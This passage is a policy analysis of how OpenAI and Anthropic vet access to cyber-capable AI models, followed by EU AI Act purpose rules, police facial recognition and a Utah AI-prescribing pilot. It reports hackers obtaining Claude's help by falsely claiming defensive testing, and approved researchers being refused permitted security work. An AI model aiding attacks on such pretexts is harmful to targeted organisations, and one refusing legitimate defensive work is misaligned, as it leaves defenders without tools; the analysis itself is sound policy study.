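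The gap in hacking may differ from the gap in general ability. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 scored 32.2% overall in the evaluation, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

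Three months later, Moonshot's new model more than doubled K3's score on the company's own test. Because the tests differ, this result doesn't show how the new model would do against the simulated network, but it does make the July results a poor guide to the gap in December.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the strongest closed models were still clearly ahead on the hardest tasks. Their advantage was more in sustaining a long operation, recovering from setbacks and finishing it than in security knowledge. If that is still true, Daybreak Red mainly withholds help with long, difficult attacks and does less to stop an attacker who needs one working exploit.

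An attacker also needs a model that complies with requests, not just a capable one. The government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Without Red access, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests. An attacker who can't get Red approval may therefore already do better with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses, even if the stronger model stays months ahead.

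### Whether the delay is worth the burden

OpenAI predicted in February that open-weight models would soon have these capabilities too, so it does not expect its vetting to keep them scarce. Brockman argues that defenders have a temporary "window" to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools.

In a hypothetical case, a new closed model can find 120 serious flaws in a company's software, and the company's engineers can fix 20 a month. If open models catch up after four months, the company will have fixed 80 flaws, and attackers can use the open models to look for the other 40. If open models take ten months, the company will have fixed all 120 with four months to spare. If the company spends the first month of a four-month lead waiting for approval to use the closed model, it will fix only 60.

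A software maker's fixes protect every customer who installs them. When GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws that together broke a protective barrier in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI's researchers reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Giving early access to the small number of groups that maintain browsers, operating systems and databases could therefore achieve more than giving it to thousands of companies that only use the software.

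OpenAI announced in August that the model had found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater control, and that OpenAI was working with others to repair them. The announcement doesn't say how many they had fixed. The best measure of the benefit would be how many repairs reached users before an open model could find the same flaws.

Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM 5.3, a free model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Defenders who use the window to find hundreds of flaws also need to deliver updates faster, or attackers can use each fix to locate a flaw before users are protected.

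The argument against the gate is that malicious users can get around it more easily than honest ones. The hypothetical gate stopped 80 of 100 malicious applicants and refused 990 honest ones, or about 12 for each malicious applicant stopped. If 60 of those 80 can carry out their plans with a free model, the gate prevents harm from only 20, and it refuses about 50 honest applicants for each of them. US exchanges made a related complaint about foreign and private competitors in derivatives.

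Honest users can switch to open-weight models too. If half of the 990 find one that is good enough, 495 go without, or about 25 for each malicious user who is actually stopped. Some may be unable to switch because their employer forbids it or they lack the computers to run a very large model. Approved users also have to do paperwork and wait for access.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some useful defensive work needs no approval, though. When Brockman used the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol on his own website, it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. The approval requirement is a small obstacle for people who own a small website and a much larger one for those who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

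Open-weight models also make it harder to tell whether vetting works. OpenAI identifies its approved users and monitors what they do, so a careful criminal has good reason to use a slightly worse open-weight model that leaves no record with a developer. If OpenAI then found very little misuse among approved users, vetting may have worked, or the criminals may never have applied.

The delay is a good reason for vetting only until an open-weight model can reliably do the same damaging work as the closed ones. After that, OpenAI would be asking defenders for documents even though attackers could do the work without providing any. The company could test for this by running each major open-weight model on the tasks it reserves for Red. If the model matched its own, OpenAI could move those tasks to Blue or open them to everyone. It has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra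 from Red to Blue, but it has not tied that change to what open-weight models can do.

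## Anthropic's selected partners and tiered verification for security work

OpenAI lets security workers apply for access, but Anthropic at first chose its users itself. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Six months later it merged Glasswing with a programme that anyone in security work can apply to.

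### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release the model to the public, because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

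In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

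Choosing partners this way makes their purpose easy to judge. Microsoft owns Windows and suffers if it is insecure, so Anthropic hardly needed to ask why Microsoft wanted to look for flaws in it. False approvals should be rare among such partners.

Limiting access to selected partners leaves out a very large number of defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the figure is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand of them.

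### How large the capability gain was

Keeping a model from the public is worth the drawbacks only if the model can do something that public models can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for a known one.

Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring this ability, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

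The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 such flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But these organisations had also just received a lot of free computing, and they might have found many of the same flaws by using as much computing on an older model.

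The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked code in the world, so this is weak evidence about ordinary software, but it suggests earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

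The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". Epoch AI's review supports some doubt about that belief, but not Schneier's flat denial.

The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger for exploit writing than for finding flaws. Attackers who can find flaws with other models lose little when Anthropic withholds that ability, but defenders without access lose a better tool. Anthropic's lead in exploit writing was seven months in April, so it would have run out in about November if other developers kept to the trend, although Anthropic has released stronger Mythos models since.

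### What the partners found and fixed

Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month or so, according to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities by July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. That may be right, but the estimate could be too high if partners who had found more flaws were more likely to answer.

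Repairs have been much slower. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public figures in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out the counts:

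| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reported finding | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public register | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

So maintainers had fixed about 4% of the distinct flaws in the register. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%. Some of the increase may come from better counting, since Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

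Checking reports takes work too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of them were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, so its results can't refute that average, but volunteers still have to read the incorrect reports.

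In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears in the register. This is a fair objection to judging all of Glasswing by 217 repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

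The difference is probably that Mozilla has paid engineers who can change Firefox. An organisation that can repair what it finds is a better candidate for early access than one that can only report it to somebody else, even if both have equally honest purposes. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now offers maintainers free scans on request, which lets them decide when the reports arrive.

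### The three tiers

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams access to its less powerful models with fewer blocks. The program had a single level of access for anyone whose work had "a legitimate defensive purpose", according to Anthropic's earlier instructions. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined the two programmes into three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

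As with OpenAI's Red tier, approval mainly reduces refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest Mythos uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is publicly available with safeguards that block sensitive work.

The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
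| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a testing record or security programme | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

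Most operators of power stations and hospitals belong in the Defense tier, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier, Specialized. That tier is for teams that attack such systems with permission, for example to test flight controls or transfers between banks.

The seat caps are a sensible control because Anthropic can enforce them without judging anybody's motives. Every administrator counts towards the cap. If an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. In the upper two tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. A bank with 200 testers would have to choose 75 of them, which is inconvenient but leaves fewer accounts to steal or lend.

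Applicants also have to attest to security controls. Defense users need multi-factor sign-in, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026. The upper tiers already require phishing-resistant sign-in, along with background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's software checks some account settings and keeps a workspace inactive until they are correct, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation for background checks.

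A company's own red team, meaning staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The published list for outside testing firms includes accreditation or a work record but not this confirmation. Permission matters more for an outside firm because it works on other people's systems. The tier covers only authorised testing, but a firm's application contains little evidence that its next test will be authorised.

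### A small firm's application

The 12-person firm from the OpenAI example tests hospital networks, so it needs Red Team access. The cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense, so the firm first needs a different kind of account. An administrator then applies for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number along with their own details.

Next the firm has to show that it really does this work. The simplest way is one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. If it has none, it needs all of the following:

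- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Such evidence is a stronger check on an applicant's work than the ID and basic business information in OpenAI's verification step. A client reference is probably the most useful evidence because it comes from someone who authorized the firm to attack a real system. Redacting a report protects the client but makes the report harder to confirm.

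If four experienced testers left a large company eight months ago to start their own, they don't meet the one-year rule, however good their references. They could still qualify by getting credit for a newly discovered flaw, which would be good evidence of skill and responsible reporting but little evidence of whom they will test next year.

If the hospital firm qualifies for Defense access, it gets that access while it waits for the Red Team decision. It can't edit or cancel the application in the meantime.

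Red Team approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent research, such as bug bounty work. Testing a hospital's systems for a fee needs separate approval as a "managed service", and the firm can't apply for that until Anthropic has approved it for internal use. The firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If both reviews met their targets, the firm could start client work about three weeks after first applying.

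The extra step limits resale. The firm's own staff must run the model and review the results, and the hospital may receive a finished report but may not type requests or see raw output. Each service needs its own approval. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that customers can use without directing the model, but it does not yet consider products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, and that someone who can receive only a patch or an alert has much less chance to misuse it.

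That reasoning reduces the need for a purpose test. If a hospital can get patches from a tool that never writes exploits for it, Anthropic needs to know much less about the hospital. Such a tool doesn't help a penetration tester, whose client is paying for proof that an attack works.

If Anthropic refuses its application, the firm can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The short wait helps honest applicants that picked the wrong account type or forgot a document, but it also gives dishonest applicants many tries. With a two-week review and a one-week wait, a persistent applicant could try about 17 times a year. This matters less if reviewers compare each application with the earlier ones, since a changed story is itself evidence.

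### Bans and records

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Most of these bans apply regardless of purpose. A hospital might have a good reason to pay someone to flood its website with traffic and see whether it stays up, but no approval permits this. That limitation is tolerable if testers can do such work with other tools. Only the ban on stated malicious intent depends on what users say about their aims, and it will mostly catch people who carelessly reveal them.

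Participants must also let Anthropic retain data about their use to monitor for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Software flags suspicious activity and, by default, people can review the flags. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters.

The trade is awkward for the testing firm because its requests may describe flaws that a hospital has not yet repaired, and anyone who broke into those records would learn where to attack. In April, organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from keeping their data could not join, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most advanced models may now join without data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system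 that would store the data in a cloud account the customer controls and run automated monitoring there.

### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every new application for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Involving officials makes sense because they may know about front companies and hostile intelligence services that a private firm can't investigate. But Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* lists the US government among the organisations that had Mythos by June, so the government is helping to decide who else can have a model it uses itself.

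This could be uncomfortable for a foreign applicant. A European grid operator, for example, would have to explain which attacks it wants to rehearse on its own network, and another country's officials would help decide whether to allow it. Some operators will accept that from an ally, but others may prefer a weaker model they can run themselves.

Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A new applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and must list the work it can't do with Red Team access. Members faced separate security requirements when they joined, but many joined to scan their own code, which a new applicant would normally do under a lower tier.

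The government can also overrule the company, so Anthropic's approval was evidently not enough on its own for access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's notices, the model became unavailable, and the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved this and export controls were lifted.

### Where the controls failed

The best-known false claim of a defensive purpose predates these programmes. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers got Claude's help by telling it that they were doing defensive security testing. Singh and Dastin of Reuters note that they attacked around 30 organisations.

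The 2026 programme asks applicants to make a claim like the hackers' in an application, with supporting documents, so that a reviewer can check it. An impostor without evidence should be much less likely to succeed under this system.

As in biology, a hostile state could still work through a genuine organisation. Anthropic addresses this by considering an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that a government compels the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors are reasonable, but they concern where an applicant is and whom it works for, so an honest tester in a country Anthropic considers risky can be rejected and have no way to improve the application.

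The second failure involved people who never faced a purpose test. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond one outside vendor or affected its own systems. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when the report came out. Anthropic's statement did not confirm the report, but if the report is accurate, careful selection of partners did not stop people close to a supplier from using the model.

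Blocking legitimate work is the more common problem. In April a security practitioner complained in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that new guardrails had interrupted research with Claude. Another researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. That speed helps honest users, but it also suggests that the earlier programme could not have examined the researcher's purpose in much depth, at least in that case.

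Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows while it refines the safeguards. These refusals are particularly frustrating for a firm that has already produced its documents, and they weaken the incentive to apply. Anthropic could measure the problem by counting how often approved users in each tier appeal a block and are right.

### Who should decide

Anthropic currently decides which of its own customers have a good enough reason to use a powerful hacking tool. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

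Speed is one argument for this arrangement. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense access in two days, while the CFTC once had up to a year to rule on a futures contract. A hospital can't wait during a break-in for a public agency to consult and publish a notice. The threat also changes quickly. Between April and October, Anthropic replaced a closed group of partners with three tiers and released several new models. A regulator would have struggled to rewrite its rules at that pace.

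Anthropic can also test which requests to its models give an attacker real help and set the tiers accordingly. An outside body would need to get the results from Anthropic or repeat the tests.

The most persuasive argument is that Anthropic can see how customers use its models. Within days, it can compare a firm's requests with the work the firm said it would do, and cut off access if they don't match. But it will see less when customers are exempt from data retention.

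But the company earns money from the customers it approves. Members of Glasswing were to pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In June, Dawn described wider access to Mythos's capabilities as a way for Anthropic to keep its commercial momentum while it and OpenAI raced to go public. Refusing large customers is therefore expensive, but a bad approval could lead to a disaster associated with Anthropic, so the company's incentives do not all favour leniency.

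The conflict is sharper with security companies, because Anthropic competes with some of them. It sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches, and on 21 August it began using Mythos 5 for these scans. It was helping selected partners build Mythos into their own products, but in early October it was not yet taking applications from other makers of such products. Anthropic had a safety reason to start with a product it controlled. But a rival that wanted to offer something similar had to ask Anthropic for permission and describe its product in the application.

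Approval also brings a company publicity. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one security company's acceptance as news. Customers may begin to treat acceptance as a mark of quality, and refusal would then hurt a firm's reputation as well as deny it the use of a model.

The rules favour established firms, even if nobody intends this. Accreditations cost money, and a long record takes years to build. The first partners were mostly large companies, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic has since allowed independent researchers and small testing firms without accreditation to qualify, which partly addresses the problem. Established firms still have an advantage, partly because they have more records for a reviewer to check.

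Finally, applicants whom Anthropic refuses can only apply to it again, whereas the EU's law on explosive ingredients lets people who are refused a licence appeal. Neither Anthropic's help pages nor OpenAI's give figures for refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic treats small or foreign firms fairly. Schneier similarly complains that the company withholds the details of Glasswing's results and "just says 'trust us'".

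Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. It did not propose that the body vet applicants. If the body made the first decision on every applicant, decisions would be much slower, and it would not see how people used the models.

The panel could hear appeals, though. Most applicants would still get an answer from Anthropic in days, and the few who disputed a refusal could show their evidence to someone who does not sell competing products. The panel would have to keep some reasons secret, particularly those from intelligence agencies, but it could still catch a mistaken identity or a rule applied too rigidly, such as the one-year registration requirement applied to four testers with 15 years' experience each.

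## Laws and proposals that require an AI use to be justified in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the access rules for their own models and can change them at any time. A few governments have started to require by law that people justify certain uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest attempt. For most AI systems, the maker's declared purpose determines which duties apply, and nobody has to approve that purpose. But police must justify their purpose to a judge or a similar authority before they use live facial recognition.

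### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit.

In both cases the answer depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Authorities determine what the provider intended from its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents.

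Suppose two firms build software on the same language model. One sells its product for summarising meetings and the other for ranking job applicants. Only the second firm has a high-risk system, although the first firm's product might rank applicants just as well.

The second firm must manage risks, keep detailed technical documentation and register the system in a public EU database. It doesn't have to show that employers need such software or that it benefits applicants. For most uses on the list, the provider also assesses its own compliance, much as US exchanges certify their own contracts. The Act therefore sorts systems by purpose, and a high-risk purpose leads to more requirements rather than a refusal.

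An AI company that wants to avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems has a reason to understate what its product does, whereas a trader who wants a hedger's exemption has a reason to exaggerate the commercial purpose of a trade.

### How a provider might draft its way out

The concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law, and it suits single-purpose products better than general-purpose ones such as chatbots. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by the news service MLex, describes the arguments lawyers were preparing before the EU gave any guidance. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thought that makers of general-purpose systems could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely failing to prevent one. Some makers had already added licence terms that forbade high-risk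 uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the provider's advertising promotes them.

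For example, a company might sell an office assistant whose terms forbid using it for recruitment, while its website carries a success story about a customer who used it to shortlist candidates. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk. To change that, the company would have to remove the story, take recruitment out of its sample prompts and sales presentations, and put the same exclusion in the contract and the manual. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) suggests that this may be difficult, because many makers advertise their models for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions.

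A provider willing to give up that advertising can still avoid the requirements through the wording of its documents. The draft's general principles concern how a provider describes and positions its system, and do not require it to block the excluded use in software. The office assistant's documents could rule out ranking candidates while the software still ranked them for anyone who asked. Regulators could make this harder by asking for usage data. A provider that knows one in twenty of its business customers uploads CVs for ranking can hardly claim it never intended that use, even if its manual excludes it.

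A narrower set of exemptions also covers systems on the list that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing them, or prepare material for a person to assess. These systems are not considered high-risk. Software that finds duplicate CVs could qualify, unlike software that scores candidates. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider must document its reasoning and register the exemption.

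The Commission has anticipated some relabelling. According to DLA Piper, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts, because authorities will consider what the parts do together. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not remove that status either, since it does not change what the system is for. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) takes the guidelines' more than 130 pages of examples as a sign that the Commission means to apply the rules broadly. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

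#### When the customer becomes the provider

Even if a provider successfully excludes a use, anyone who changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that uses the office assistant to rank candidates, in breach of its terms, could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called this a "massive time bomb" because a company might not know it had happened. A single recruiter could start pasting CVs into the assistant without telling anyone, though it was unclear whether that would be enough. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so an employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

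Making the employer responsible makes some sense, since it chose a use that the maker forbade. But the employer cannot inspect the maker's training data, and the maker does not know how the employer weighs the scores. A carefully drafted exclusion shifts the burden to the employer, which knows less about the model than the maker does.

#### The dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council, which represents the member states, had given final approval to amendments that delay them. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

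Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so without standards it has to guess more about what authorities will accept.

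### Live facial recognition by police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those of people the police are looking for. Article 5 of the Act bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament.

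Suppose a nine-year-old girl has disappeared, and a witness saw a man leading her towards a railway station. The police want to run facial recognition at two stations for 12 hours. Before they can, their country must have passed a law that permits this, and the police must have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database.

They then send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds them. The judge must find, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate for finding the girl. The permission must be limited to what is strictly necessary in how long it lasts, where it applies and whom the police may look for. In an emergency, the police can start first and request permission within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

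If the same police force wants to catch pickpockets at the station, it fails at the first step because theft is not on the list. Showing how many stolen wallets it could recover would not change that result.

This is a true purpose test and a fairly demanding one. The judge can read the missing-person report and the witness statement, which exist independently of the request, and earns nothing by approving it. An AI company that vets a security researcher usually has no such independent evidence and has a financial interest in approving the request. The police also request permission for one operation at a time, so the judge does not have to predict how they may later use the system.

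The judge hears mainly from the police, however, and may find it hard to refuse when a child is missing. Police may also be able to avoid the stricter test for live footage by searching recordings instead. They can generally seek authorisation for these searches up to 48 hours afterwards, and may need none for a first attempt to identify a suspect if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The Act treats footage with a short delay as live, so waiting a few minutes does not avoid the stricter test, but police who can wait until the next day may well prefer to use recordings.

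A system used for a legitimate purpose can still be inaccurate. If 50,000 people walk through the station and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand, it will flag 50 innocent people while looking for one abductor. The Act partly addresses this by forbidding decisions based only on a match if they would have an adverse legal effect on someone.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let the startup Nolla Health use AI for a single medical purpose, issuing initial prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that, according to the company, no other US state regulator had authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

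*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which adults verify their identity, answer questions about their health and scan their face with a phone. The software can then choose only from treatment plans that the programme approved beforehand, all of which use creams and other treatments for the skin. The pilot excludes severe acne, and patients who need pills have to see a human clinician.

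#### Loosening the review

In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. However, KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying this stage covers the next 500 or so, which would extend it to about the 600th patient. After that, physicians check a sample of cases and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ABC News quotes the company as promising a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly checks.

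To move to the next stage, the company must reach the required number of patients, its software must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks, respectively.

The agreement target is a useful check even with only 100 patients. If physicians would agree with 90% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, the software would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The safety target is a much weaker check for rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious reaction, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 will, and a 61% chance that none of 500 will. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept for acne creams, but the same results would be little evidence that a heart drug was safe.

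In Utah's earlier pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians would review the first 250 patients' cases as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards. Physicians approve far fewer of Nolla's cases in advance, even though its software makes a first decision, which is usually harder than a renewal. Nolla's short list of mild treatments probably justifies the difference.

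#### What the state agreed to

Practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for Nolla, but only for the services in the company's proposal. Nolla is considering adding birth control, which would require a written amendment signed by every party. The company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm that the software causes.

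Utah's agreement with Nolla is "a grant of regulatory mitigation only", and the state expressly does not endorse the product. Nolla had to have the expertise, money and plans to run the pilot responsibly. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that the pilot would help the state assess whether the business model could be beneficial. Utah therefore allowed a plausible use for a year to collect proof of its benefit, whereas a strict purpose test would have required that proof first.

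Much of this evidence will come from Nolla, which sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The agreement lets the company give data to outside auditors vetted by the state, whose checks would be more credible than the company's own reports.

The state will also need different evidence to judge Nolla's stated purpose of reaching people who would otherwise wait a long time for care or go without it. Agreement with physicians shows that the prescriptions are reasonable, but not that patients lacked another way to get them. The state could ask patients how long they would have waited for a dermatologist and whether they would have seen one at all.

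Utah can waive its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, but not federal ones. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's concession as an agreement not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

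### Four proposals

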